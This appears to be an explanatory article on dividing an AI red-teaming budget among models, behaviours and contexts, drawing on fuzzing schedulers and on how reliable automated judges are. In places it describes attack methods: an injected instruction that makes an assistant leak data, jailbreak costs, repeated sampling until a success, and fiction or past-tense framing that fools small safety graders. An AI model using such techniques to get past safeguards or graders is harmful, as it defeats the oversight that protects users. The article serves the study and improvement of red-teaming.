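# Dividing a Red-Teaming Budget Across Many AI Targets: Adaptive Allocation, Equal Allocation and the Limits of the Fuzzing Analogy

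## What a red-teaming budget is spent on, and what fuzzing offers

AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail. The testers, known as a red team, might press a chatbot for instructions on building a weapon, or try to get an AI office assistant to leak a customer's data. The glossary published by NIST, the US standards agency, defines red-teaming as structured testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often done together with the system's developers. Suh (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, writes that the method began in military decision-making and that computer security borrowed it from there.

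CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares a red team to burglars whom a bank hires to attack its own vault. If they get in, the bank has a weakness to fix, and if they fail, it has some evidence of security, but only against the kinds of break-in they were equipped for. A team that only picks locks won't find out whether a clerk would open the door to a good liar. There is little agreement about red teaming beyond this basic idea, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a field without consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of the exercise.

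A red team usually has many targets to test and a fixed budget. It can give each target the same effort, or it can watch where failures turn up and send more effort there. Software testers have automated the second approach for fuzzing, the automated testing of programs with malformed inputs. Whether AI testers can use the same methods depends on what a red team spends its budget on and on the assumptions behind fuzzing.

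### Targets and how they multiply

A target is anything that receives its own share of the effort. It can be a model, a behaviour such as leaking private data, a context in which people use the model, or a combination of these. Red teams choose their targets by writing a threat model, which describes the system, its likely weaknesses and the circumstances that might expose them. CSET gives two examples. In one, an attacker hides instructions that lead a company's AI assistant to send out private data. In the other, a user with no bad intent asks a chatbot about the law, gets a false answer and acts on it. A test designed to find the first problem reveals almost nothing about the second.

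One model can also need testing several times, because its risks depend on how it is used. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on their work at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out that a model poses much greater risks when summarising patient records than when helping people with creative writing.

The number of targets grows quickly. Four models, ten behaviours and five contexts make 4 × 10 × 5 = 200 targets, so a budget of 10,000 attempts allows 50 for each. A fifth model adds 50 targets and cuts each target's share to 40. Testers may drop some of the 200 before they start. Bullwinkel and colleagues note, for example, that there is little point in attacking a small model with encoded messages it cannot read. Even so, the number of targets generally rises. By October 2024 Microsoft's red team had run more than 80 operations on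 over 100 products, and the volume and widening scope of the work had made fully manual testing impractical.

Whether an allocation is equal also depends on how a team defines a target. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models against 7,826 harmful requests, sorted into 10 categories and 55 subcategories. If each pairing of a model with a subcategory is a target, there are 165 targets. But the subcategories held between 28 and 599 requests, so the same effort per request meant about 21 times as much effort on the largest subcategory as on the smallest.

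### What an attempt costs

An attempt is one trial against a target, either a single prompt or a whole conversation, plus judging the result. The most obvious expense is model calls, and one attempt can require many. In one of Franco's campaigns, an attacking model could revise a request 12 times in each of 8 parallel streams, for up to 96 prompts per request, while a scorer assessed the replies along the way. Franco abandoned that campaign against the newest of the three models because of the cost.

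A judge, which may be a model or a person and can be wrong, then decides whether the output counts as a failure. Franco sent every apparent success to a panel of five judge models from five vendors. Re-examining 6,840 attempts required 34,200 verdicts.

Human review is easier to overlook when budgeting. Of the 18 tools in CSET's survey that could run tests directly against a model, over half used an AI system to score the answers, and none offered explicit support for human scoring. A team that wants people to check the results must arrange and pay for that separately. Suh argues that automated red-teaming at scale still needs human oversight to take account of context. Some checks also need specialists. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, published by the data and evaluation company Scale AI, recommend that cybersecurity experts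 judge whether the software an AI agent has built is dangerous.

Experts also devise attacks, and the hours this takes vary widely from one target to another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported from work at the UK's AI Security Institute that a jailbreak (a way around a model's safety rules) took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The effort varies as widely between models as between behaviours. The Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, and the more resistant one took about 40 times as much expert effort.

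The spread is just as wide when measured in money. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find the price of reliably jailbreaking each into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two of the models broke for under $300 each, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) for the other two below an estimated $14,000. A red team that allowed $1,000 per model would have broken the first two with most of their share unspent and, on these estimates, learned only that the other two cost more than $1,000 to break.

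### How fuzzing works

In *AI Red Teaming*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA treats AI red-teaming as part of established software testing and evaluation, because AI systems are a type of software. Fuzzing is also a form of software testing, and is much older than AI red-teaming. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) credits the word to Miller and colleagues, who used it in 1990 for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs.

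Many fuzzing programs, called fuzzers, start from a seed, usually a well-formed input such as a valid image file. The fuzzer mutates the seed by changing a few bytes or deleting a chunk, runs the program being tested on the result, and repeats this very quickly. Occasionally a mutated input makes the program crash, meaning that it stops abruptly because it tried to do something the computer does not allow. A crash is a good sign of a bug, and nobody has to interpret it. Manès and colleagues use the term "bug oracle" for the mechanism that determines whether a run has broken the rules. In early fuzzers, the oracle checked only for crashes.

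Crashes can be rare, so a fuzzer needs something else to guide its search. Many modern fuzzers use coverage, a measure of how much of the program's code the tests have executed. A program takes different branches depending on its input. When a mutated file reaches a branch that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer can keep that file and mutate it further, since the newly reached code may contain undiscovered bugs. Coverage thus serves as a progress signal, a measurement used to guess where more testing will be useful.

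In *Fuzzing at Scale*, Nikolić and Jain (2024) distinguish deep fuzzing, which spends large resources on a single program to find well-hidden bugs, from wide fuzzing, which spreads resources over many programs to find the easy bugs in each. They expect wide fuzzing to use fewer resources per bug, because each further bug in the same program takes more resources to find than the last. Deep fuzzing still makes sense for a small set of critical programs that must withstand serious attackers.

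Wide fuzzing needs a scheduler, the rule that decides which target gets the next slice of the budget. The simplest scheduler cycles through the targets in turn. If a machine with four processor cores runs for ten hours on 40 programs, each program gets one hour of processor time. This is uniform allocation, which gives every target the same effort whatever the tests have found. Adaptive allocation instead adjusts the effort based on the results so far.

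Nikolić and Jain treat the adaptive case as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in decision theory. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and each pull both earns something and teaches the gambler about that machine. Always playing the best machine so far risks missing a better one, but sampling endlessly wastes money on bad ones. In fuzzing, the machines are programs and the payout is new coverage. Schedulers built on this idea, the most elaborate being Boian, did up to 30% better than giving each program equal turns.

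### The case for moving effort, and why equal shares persist

The proposal carried over from fuzzing is to watch the progress on each red-teaming target and move effort toward those that still yield findings. A finding is a confirmed failure that differs from those already recorded for that target.

An invented example shows the attraction of adaptive allocation. Of the 200 targets from before, suppose 20 fail in one attempt out of ten and the other 180 in one out of a thousand. If the team splits the 10,000 attempts equally, giving each target 50, it can expect about 109 failures, but nine tenths of the budget will go to the 180 targets that produce only about nine of them. If it instead gives every target ten attempts and splits the remaining 8,000 equally among those that have failed at least once, it can expect around 725 failures.

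Adaptive allocation can miss weak targets. In the same example, a target that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of showing no failures in its first ten attempts, so about 7 of the 20 weak targets will look sound after the first round and receive no more attempts. The total of 725 is also a count of failures, and if most of them repeat a few underlying weaknesses, the number of distinct findings may be hardly larger than before.

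Recorded trials of an AI agent that handled airline customers' bookings provide some evidence of such waste. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) report that 24 of the 70 scenarios never failed, and that uniform allocation put 34% of its trials into those 24. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model by now, so the exact share may well differ for current systems. Each scenario also had only 6 to 17 trials on record, too few to establish that any of the 24 was safe.

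The gaps between models are larger. Oathout and colleagues report that, on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) produced a violation 44% of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. That is about 810 violations against fewer than 19. A scheduler built to find more violations would send the next thousand prompts to the open-weight model, but it's much less clear that the red team would learn anything from another violation there.

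Equal shares are still the default, partly because they are convenient. CSET found that most red-teaming tools run a fixed series of prompts through a fixed pipeline, so they cannot adjust to results. Equal shares are common in fuzzing too. Google's OSS-Fuzz, which tests around a thousand open-source programs, gives each an equal share of computing time. Nikolić and Jain observe that equal shares have mostly suited systems with enough spare processors that no program has to wait for another.

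A better reason than convenience for equal effort is that it makes results easier to compare. Franco made the same 15,652 attempts on each of the three Anthropic models, using the same requests and two kinds of attack. The share of attempts that produced confirmed jailbreaks was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because a different attacking model drove the tests of Fable 5.1, but that model's higher rate can't be explained by a larger number of attempts. FAR.AI also needed identical conditions, because it wanted a ranking.

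The best allocation also depends on the purpose of the test. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, who argue for adaptive allocation, accept that a team estimating average accuracy may do best to spread its trials over many items, with few trials on each. They favor concentrating trials when the aim is to discover failures. They weight failures by consequence, so a failure in a scenario that calls for an irreversible action counts five times as much as one in a read-only request. A red team that must report on every target has another reason to be careful with adaptive allocation, because a scheduler that stops testing a target early collects little evidence about it.

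### What the fuzzing version assumes

A red team that adopts a fuzzing scheduler takes on six assumptions along with it.

1. An automatic and reliable oracle decides after every test whether the target has failed, as a crash does in fuzzing without anyone having to look.
2. Findings are distinct enough to count, so that testers can separate a new failure from another encounter with an old one.
3. A cheap progress signal, which in fuzzing is newly reached code, predicts where further findings will come from.
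4. Returns decline with effort, so that a target yields fewer new findings per hour the longer the team works on it.
5. Targets are independent of one another and stay fixed, so that work on one leaves the rest as they were and earlier results still describe the same system.
6. Findings are of comparable worth, so that a scheduler can add them up across targets and aim for the largest total.

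## How a fuzzing scheduler moves time between programs

Work on these schedulers goes back to at least 2013, when a group at Carnegie Mellon University asked how to divide fuzzing time among many programs. *Scheduling Black-box Mutational Fuzzing* (Woo, 2013) treats every pairing of a program with a seed file as a separate option. The scheduler picks one pair to fuzz each turn, and the goal is to find as many distinct bugs as possible before time runs out.

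The fuzzer in this work is "black-box", meaning it records only whether the program crashed or ended normally. Each run starts from the same seed and flips a few randomly chosen bits, so earlier runs don't affect later ones. Fuzzing one pair is therefore like drawing repeatedly from the same urn with replacement.

This problem resembles a multi-armed bandit, but the standard theory doesn't quite fit because a program contains a finite number of bugs. A slot machine that pays well keeps paying well, whereas finding the same bug twice adds nothing. Woo instead uses the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many cereal boxes a collector must buy to complete a set of M different coupons when each box contains one. With ten equally common coupons, the collector needs about 29 boxes on average, ten of them for the last coupon. In fuzzing, the coupons are bugs. Some are far rarer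 than others, and nobody knows in advance how many there are or how rare each one is.

Without that knowledge, no scheduler can be best in general. Woo cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A scheduler can outperform others only if its assumptions about where bugs lie fit the programs people actually test. Good results on file converters are therefore a reason to use a scheduler on similar programs, but a much weaker reason to use it on language models.

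### Scoring pairs by the bugs they yield

The group used a statistical rule of thumb, the rule of three, to estimate how likely a pair is to produce something new. If an event hasn't occurred in n independent trials, its probability is below 3/n with 95% confidence, because a more likely event would probably have occurred by then. After 3,000 runs with only familiar outcomes, the chance of a new one on the next run is below about 0.1%, and this bound shrinks with every further run.

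The group tried five scores for each pair. One is the number of distinct bugs found so far. Two divide the bugs found by the number of runs or by the time spent on the pair. The other two follow the rule of three and divide three by the runs or by the time.

They combined each of the five scores with two selection rules, making ten methods. Weighted-random selection gives pairs with higher scores a better chance of being chosen, while ε-greedy selection usually takes the highest-scoring pair and occasionally picks one at random. Three more methods ignore the scores, one of which cycles through the pairs. The group ran all 13 methods in two versions, one with turns of a fixed number of runs and one with turns of a fixed length of time, for a total of 26 algorithms.

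Testing 26 schedulers separately would have taken a huge amount of computing time, so Woo and colleagues fuzzed each of 200 program-seed pairs for ten days and logged every crash, using 48,000 processor hours in total. Half of the pairs combined the video tool FFmpeg with 100 different seeds, and the other half combined 100 file converters with one seed each. A simulator could then replay the logs in the order any scheduler would have chosen, with no further fuzzing. It could also work out the best possible schedule in hindsight, which served as an upper limit for comparison.

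The best-performing scheduler chose pairs at random, weighted by bugs found per unit of time, and gave each turn a fixed amount of time. On average, it found 1.5 times more unique bugs than the bandit then used in CERT's widely known Basic Fuzzing Framework. CERT's bandit also used weighted-random selection, but it scored pairs by bugs per run and gave each turn a fixed number of runs.

The two approaches give different results when programs differ in speed. Suppose two programs each reveal a bug every 1,000 runs, but a run takes a hundredth of a second on one and a full second on the other. They score the same on bugs per run, although a turn of 1,000 runs lasts ten seconds on the fast program and nearly 17 minutes on the slow one. On bugs per unit of time, the fast program scores 100 times higher. A red team faces the same choice, since one attempt may be a single prompt and another a search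 through 96 prompts.

Woo's model also makes two simplifications that matter for red-teaming. It assumes that different pairs never share a bug, which is doubtful when 100 of the pairs involve the same program. It also leaves out the time needed to sort crashes into distinct bugs. The equivalent work in red-teaming is judging outputs, which can take a large part of the budget.

### Scoring programs by new coverage

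Nikolić and Jain fuzzed about 5,000 Ubuntu programs and found bugs in only 675, so a scheduler that counted bugs could not have told the others apart.

Their schedulers therefore use coverage, measured in edges, where an edge is a step from one block of code to another. They aim to maximise Σ Cov(Pᵢ), the total coverage across all programs Pᵢ. Every edge counts equally, so a large program can contribute far more to the total than a small one.

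Since there are more programs than processor cores, Nikolić and Jain divide time into short slices. At the start of each slice, the scheduler pauses the program that has been running longest, so its only decision is which paused program to resume. Their experiments used 30 cores and slices of a tenth of a second, so a resumed program ran for 30 slices, or three seconds, before it was paused again. Shorter slices waste less time on unproductive programs, but the computer spends more time switching between programs.

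Nikolić and Jain's baseline is round-robin, the equal-turns scheduler, which always resumes the program that has waited longest.

Their simplest bandit uses the ε-greedy rule. With ε = 0.1, it picks a random paused program one time in ten and otherwise resumes the program with the most coverage per unit of time so far. The random picks give another chance to a program that did badly in its first turn, since its score can't change while it is paused.

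This bandit works best when each program yields new coverage at a steady rate. In fuzzing, that rate falls over time because the fuzzer reaches the easy branches early and then spends most of its time on the hard ones. A program's average over the whole campaign includes those early gains, so it overstates how much new coverage the program is likely to yield next.

The next scheduler deals with this by discounting old results. Let cᵢ be the new coverage from a program's i-th period of fuzzing and tᵢ the length of that period, with n the latest period. The program's score is then

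Σ cᵢγⁿ⁻ⁱ / Σ tᵢγⁿ⁻ⁱ

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The latest period has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on.

In an invented example, program A yields 100, 20, 5 and 2 new edges in its first four slices, while program B yields 20 in each. B's score is 20 under either method, and A's falls as follows with γ = 0.5.

| Slices of A so far | New edges in the latest slice | Plain average | Discounted score |
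|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 46.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 41.7 | 22.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 31.8 | 11.7 |

The last discounted score is (100 × 0.125 + 20 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / (0.125 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1), or 22 / 1.875, which is about 11.7. After four slices, A still ranks above B by plain average but below it by discounted score. If A kept yielding two edges per slice, its plain average would not fall below B's 20 until the seventh slice. Slices five to seven would find 6 edges in A, while the same three slices spent on B would have found 60.

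Heavy discounting (a low γ) makes the scheduler react quickly to real declines, but also to bad luck. If B's fourth slice had happened to yield nothing, B's discounted score would have dropped to 9.3 and the scheduler would have gone back to A, although B was still the better choice.

Nikolić and Jain doubt that anyone can find the best γ in advance, so Boian, their final scheduler, cycles through 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Each slice lasts a tenth of a second, so the weight of a result halves after about 0.7, 7 or 69 more seconds of fuzzing that program. At 0.9 the score depends almost entirely on the program's latest three-second turn, while at 0.999 it reflects the last few minutes of fuzzing.

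Boian also raises ε during the campaign, from 0.01 to 0.75. At first nearly every choice goes to the program with the highest score, and by the end three choices out of four are random. Nikolić and Jain justify this by arguing that past coverage becomes a worse guide over time, because once the easy branches are gone, the remaining ones are about equally hard in every program. Because ε never reaches 1, programs that have done well always keep some advantage.

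So Boian moves back towards equal shares as its information gets worse. A red team could copy that feature without adopting anything else from fuzzing.

### More coverage in total, less in most programs

Nikolić and Jain compared the four schedulers on 1,000 randomly chosen Ubuntu programs, with an average of 15 minutes each, and on 345 programs from OSS-Fuzz, with an average of an hour each. They measured total coverage across all programs and a score they call voting, which is the share of programs that got better coverage than under the rival scheduler minus the share that got worse coverage. The table compares each bandit with round-robin.

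| Scheduler | Ubuntu, total coverage | Ubuntu, voting | OSS-Fuzz, total coverage | OSS-Fuzz, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bandit | +15% | −47 points | +11% | −17 points |
| Discounted bandit | +19% | −19 points | +9% | −3 points |
| Boian | +29% | +8 points | +10% | +9 points |

All three bandits beat round-robin on total coverage. On the Ubuntu programs, each refinement increased coverage. On OSS-Fuzz, the simple bandit did as well as Boian, so the whole gain there seems to come from favouring productive programs rather than from the refinements.

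The voting results are much less favorable. The simple bandit raised total coverage on the Ubuntu programs by 15%, but it left far more programs with worse coverage than with better. That can happen when a few programs supply most of the gains. Suppose a scheduler takes time from nine small programs, which lose 50 edges each, and gives it to a large one, which gains 1,000. Total coverage rises by 550 edges, but nine of the ten programs have worse coverage.

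For a red team that has to report on every target, the vote is a better measure than the total. A team that tracked only the total would have missed the vote's result and called the simple bandit a success.

Boian did better on both measures despite dividing time very unequally. Round-robin gave each Ubuntu program about 900 seconds, while Boian gave the least favoured program 119 seconds and the most favoured 8,878. Boian sets no minimum time per program. The 119 seconds amount to about 40 turns, many of which probably came from the random picks.

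Scheduling mattered about as much as the quality of the fuzzer. On the Ubuntu programs, replacing the older fuzzer AFL with the stronger AFL++ under round-robin raised total coverage by 14%, while keeping AFL and replacing round-robin with Boian raised it by 41%. On OSS-Fuzz, switching to AFL++ raised total coverage by 11% and switching to Boian raised it by 10%, but AFL++ with round-robin beat AFL with Boian on more programs than it lost on.

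Nikolić and Jain ran each experiment only once. They say that repeating them all would have taken about a month, and argue that luck largely averages out over so many programs. That is reasonable for total coverage, unless a few large programs dominate the sum, but the voting margins are less reliable. If each program were equally likely to do better under either scheduler, chance alone would typically move the vote by about 3 points across the 1,000 Ubuntu programs and about 5 across the 345 OSS-Fuzz programs. Boian's 8-point lead on Ubuntu is therefore probably real, but its 9-point lead on OSS-Fuzz could be luck.

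A bigger limitation is that these comparisons measured coverage, not bugs, and more coverage doesn't guarantee more bugs. Nikolić and Jain ran a separate campaign that found 4,908 bugs, using two fuzzers for three days each. But Boian scheduled the whole campaign, so it doesn't show how many bugs round-robin would have found in the same time. *Adaptive Budget Allocation for Smart-Contract Fuzzing* (2026), which studied programs that run on blockchains, found that equal shares remained a strong baseline against the feedback-driven strategies it tested.

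### Schedulers in current practice

Testers now apply the same idea to the parts of a single piece of software. A library can't run by itself, so testers write small programs called harnesses that feed mutated data to its functions. One library may need dozens of harnesses, and each can be a target with its own share of time.

CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes fuzzlab, a system that Poland's national computer emergency team is developing. A fuzzlab campaign normally has ten cycles. After each one, a variant of the multi-armed bandit gives more time to harnesses that keep finding new paths through the code and less to those that have stopped. The system also checks whether the campaign is worth continuing, for example by looking at whether coverage has levelled off and recent cycles were productive.

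In 21 days of April and May 2026, fuzzlab tested 50 open-source projects with 2,786 harnesses. It recorded more than 100,000 raw crashes, of which 696 were unique, and 141 of those were false positives. The bandit's reward is based on new paths rather than crashes, so a false positive doesn't directly give a harness more time. CERT Polska calls the system a proof of concept and doesn't compare it with equal allocation, so these figures show that a bandit can run at this scale but not how much it helps.

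A harness may stop finding new paths because the code behind it has little left to explore, or because the harness itself is faulty. A bandit alone would cut its time in both cases, which is a mistake if the harness is faulty. If a harness stalls within the first 30% of its planned time, fuzzlab has a language model rewrite it. A red team could make the same mistake by cutting time on a model that resists every attempt, since the attacks may be the wrong ones for that model.

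*Running a libextractor fuzzing campaign* reaches a similar conclusion by measurement. It covers the fuzzing of GNU libextractor, a library that reads metadata from files. The developers first gave each of 32 targets an equal 20 minutes. The rate of discovery fell 340-fold within that time, and 87% of the new edges arrived in the first 75 seconds. The developers then gave every target at least 300 seconds and divided the remaining time mainly according to how much reachable code each target had left to cover.

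This rule is based on the room left for progress, whereas Boian's is based on past progress. A target that has stalled with half its code unexplored would therefore lose time under Boian's rule and gain it under the libextractor rule. *MASFuzzer* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also gives priority to harnesses with low coverage and skips those that have passed a set threshold. It reached 8.54% more coverage on average than the best rival tool, although part of that gain comes from better harnesses.

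A floor chosen for one set of targets can easily be wrong for another. The developers raised the libextractor floor from 300 seconds to 900 after adding 16 newer targets. The new targets took a median of 690 seconds to reach 99% of their final coverage, compared with 93 seconds for the original 32, so a 300-second floor would have cut many of them off while they were still making progress.

Giving a target more time was also often the wrong fix. For the target that parses e-books, two separate 20-minute runs together covered 678 of 775 regions of code, while a single run of almost four hours covered 595 because it got stuck early on an unpromising set of inputs. The advantage of separate runs disappeared once every run began from a large collection of inputs saved from earlier campaigns. For another target, eight new seed files covered more code before any fuzzing than a 20-minute run had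 covered without them. The target with the highest yield had never been part of a campaign, so a scheduler could not have given it any time.

Other systems change allocations for reasons besides measured progress. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes a competition entry that fuzzes in time slices partly to respond to new information, such as a report of a suspected flaw. *Raise or Check?* (2026) compares five ways of assigning extra fuzzing after the regular round, using estimates of how likely the code is to contain vulnerabilities.

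### Choosing between fuzzers on one program

Closely related research keeps the program fixed and moves time between fuzzers. No single fuzzer is best on every program, so testers may run several and let a scheduler divide the time. The red-teaming equivalent is dividing effort among attack methods against one model.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BandFuzz*, use a bandit based on Thompson sampling for this purpose. They point out that raw coverage can be a misleading reward, because a fuzzer still stuck in the code that checks the input's format may have more coverage than one that has passed a difficult check leading to the main part of the program. BandFuzz therefore gives more credit for branches that took longer to discover.

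Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAROL*, measured how such rewards change over a campaign. Across nine programs, the reward rate fell in 96.7% of 1,841 cases, where each case is one fuzzer in one campaign. On eight of the nine programs, the median fuzzer's rate in the second half of the campaign was less than 5% of its rate in the first half. Declines this steep support Nikolić and Jain's decision to discount old results.

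But a scheduler has to predict which option will do best next, and a decline that all the options share doesn't help with that. Liu, Xu and colleagues divided each campaign into twelve periods and ranked the fuzzers in each. The rankings in neighbouring periods had an average correlation of only 0.059, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Rankings from two random halves of the same period agreed no better, with a correlation of 0.057, so the rankings were mostly noise and aren't evidence that the fuzzers keep changing places. A bandit that relies on short stretches of past reward would get little useful information from them, even if some fuzzers really are better than others.

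The CAROL scheduler uses 15 signals about each fuzzer's situation, including how long it has gone without progress and what code it is reaching. During the campaign, it learns how these signals relate to the next reward. This seems to be necessary, because a model trained on eight of the programs usually predicted rewards on the ninth less accurately than a model trained on the ninth itself.

The evaluation is stronger than Boian's because it counted known bugs and repeated each 24-hour campaign ten times. CAROL found an average of 34.2 unique bugs across the nine programs, while three earlier schedulers found between 28.4 and 29.0. The best single fuzzer for each program, chosen in hindsight, would have found 32.0. When the researchers removed the 15 signals, the advantage disappeared.

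These results don't carry over directly to choosing between programs. CAROL's fuzzers share the inputs they discover, so a fuzzer's prospects can improve while it waits, as the others find inputs it can build on. Nikolić and Jain fuzz each program independently, so a program's prospects don't improve while it is paused. Which case applies to a red team depends on whether it uses prompts that succeed against one model as starting points for attacks on the others. If it does, a target that looked secure an hour ago may deserve another try, even though nobody has tested it since.

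## Deciding what counts as a finding and what the budget should buy

Each scheduler described so far maximizes one quantity, either bugs found or newly covered code. A red team has to choose its goal before it can choose a scheduler. At least five are reasonable: the most distinct findings, the most targets with at least one finding, the greatest severity-weighted harm found, the most precise estimates of failure rates, or a fair comparison of models. These goals can require very different allocations.

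### One budget, five goals

Suppose a team has 300 attempts to spend on three targets. The weak target fails in 20% of attempts, the medium one in 2% and the strong one in 0.2%. With 100 attempts each, the team is almost certain to find a failure in the weak target, but has an 87% chance of finding one in the medium target and only an 18% chance in the strong one. On average, it finds a failure in about 2.05 of the three targets.

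If the aim is at least one finding in as many targets as possible, every attempt after a target's first finding is wasted, so the team can take the targets in turn and drop each one as soon as it fails. That uses about 5 attempts on the weak target and 50 on the middling one. About 245 remain for the strong one, which raises the chance of a failure there from 18% to about 39%. The team doesn't need to know in advance which target is strongest, because that is usually the one left over. The gain may matter even though the strong target rarely fails. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use of language models can make low-probability events certain to happen eventually.

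A team that wants precise failure rates would divide the budget differently. To estimate the average rate across the three targets most precisely, it would use Neyman allocation, a standard method in survey sampling. Each target gets a share proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is its failure rate, because estimates of a rate near zero vary little from sample to sample. The shares here are about 205, 72 and 23 attempts, and the standard error of the average falls to 1.1 percentage points, from 1.4 under equal shares. But the 23 attempts on the strong target would show no failures about 95% of the time. If the team instead wants the same percentage error on every rate, the shares are roughly 2, 27 and 271, so the strong target gets most of the budget.

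A fair comparison of models requires equal effort, which published comparisons don't always provide. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The winning method drew 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising one, while the other drew a single response. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. An adaptive scheduler creates the same problem between targets if the team reports the share of requests that succeeded at least once, because targets that received more attempts will look weaker.

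Distinct findings are the hardest to plan for because the best allocation depends on how many separate weaknesses cause each target's failures. If the weak target has only one weakness, every success there after the first is a repeat. If its 20% failure rate instead comes from 20 weaknesses of 1% each, 300 attempts on this target alone would expose about 19 of them. Equal shares would produce about 14 findings in total, assuming one weakness in each of the other targets. A scheduler that counts successes treats both cases the same, sending all 300 attempts to the weak target for an expected 60 successes.

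The middling target is ten times as likely to fail per attempt as the strong one. A team that ranks targets by expected harm per attempt would therefore put the strong target ahead of the middling one only if it weighted the strong target's failure as more than ten times as severe.

| What the team wants | Weak target | Middling target | Strong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most targets with a finding | about 5 | about 50 | about 245 |
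| Most precise average failure rate | 205 | 72 | 23 |
| Same percentage error in every rate | 2 | 27 | 271 |
| Fair comparison | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Most successes, repeats included | 300 | 0 | 0 |

All of these figures assume that the team can tell when a target has failed.

### What takes the place of a crash

An AI system's output is a failure only if it breaks some rule, and people can disagree about what the rule covers. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities, taken from an earlier benchmark, with the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Complying would clearly have broken the policy in one case, seven cases were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. The benchmark's creators had reported a jailbreak success rate above 80% in this category, the highest of any category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A scheduler that followed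 success rates would have concentrated testing on a category where many of the reported failures arguably didn't break the policy.

Some failures appear only when the same request is sampled many times. In the original study, Llama 2 7B, an old model, complied with 31% of the benchmark's 160 unmodified requests when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each request, at a setting that makes the output more random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The two studies used different judges, though Chouldechova and colleagues expected them to agree on most responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends plotting successes against the number of repeated requests, so that readers can distinguish a low risk per attempt from resistance to someone who keeps trying.

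Other failures show up only over several turns of a conversation. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In one scenario, a customer with dairy in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and confirms the order anyway. The agent's last reply may look fine by itself, so a judge has to compare it with the earlier turns to see the problem. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic pass/fail check flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

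In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs on 125. Its scoring form had no category for most of these bugs, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under "brand voice", and the pass-or-fail check did not use those scores. A red team can lose findings in the same way if its judge's form lists only expected failures.

### How often judges are wrong

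A judge's recall is the share of real failures it catches. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real failures.

In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) describe a red-teaming system whose planner chooses attacks based on judges' verdicts. They compared five judges for detecting malicious code. A general-purpose model following written instructions had a recall of 0.988 but a precision of only 0.625. They instead chose a smaller model they had trained for the task, with a precision of 0.882 and a recall of 0.750. They accepted the extra misses because false alarms could send the planner after weaknesses that weren't there.

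A judge can agree closely with people and still raise many false alarms. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety in audio language models, annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 90.8%. But 43 of the 46 disagreements were false alarms, often on responses that mentioned a harmful topic without saying anything harmful about it. Similarly, in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which studied AI agents with long-term memory, the judge raised 112 false alarms and missed two real failures on responses that drew on memory.

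The table gives the rates for these judges. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published counts or, for RedTWIZ, from the published precision, recall and mix of examples.

| Judge | Harmful share of test set | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RedTWIZ*, general-purpose | 59% | 0.99 | 0.63 | 84% |
| *RedTWIZ*, chosen | 59% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 14% |
| *SARSteer* | 37% | 0.98 | 0.81 | 14% |
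| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 21% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 17% |

Precision depends heavily on how common failures are, so a team can't assume that a judge's precision on a test set will hold in a campaign. The judge that Horal and colleagues chose had a precision of 0.88 when most of the examples were malicious. On a target that fails 1% of the time, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 0.05, or one real failure in every 20 flags.

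Small judges can also under-report harmful compliance. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), every tested grader with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so, in one case by more than twentyfold. On one set of responses, graders of this size reported 0.0% compliance where larger judges and human annotators found substantial compliance. Framing a request as fiction or putting it in the past tense led the small graders to classify compliant answers as evasions.

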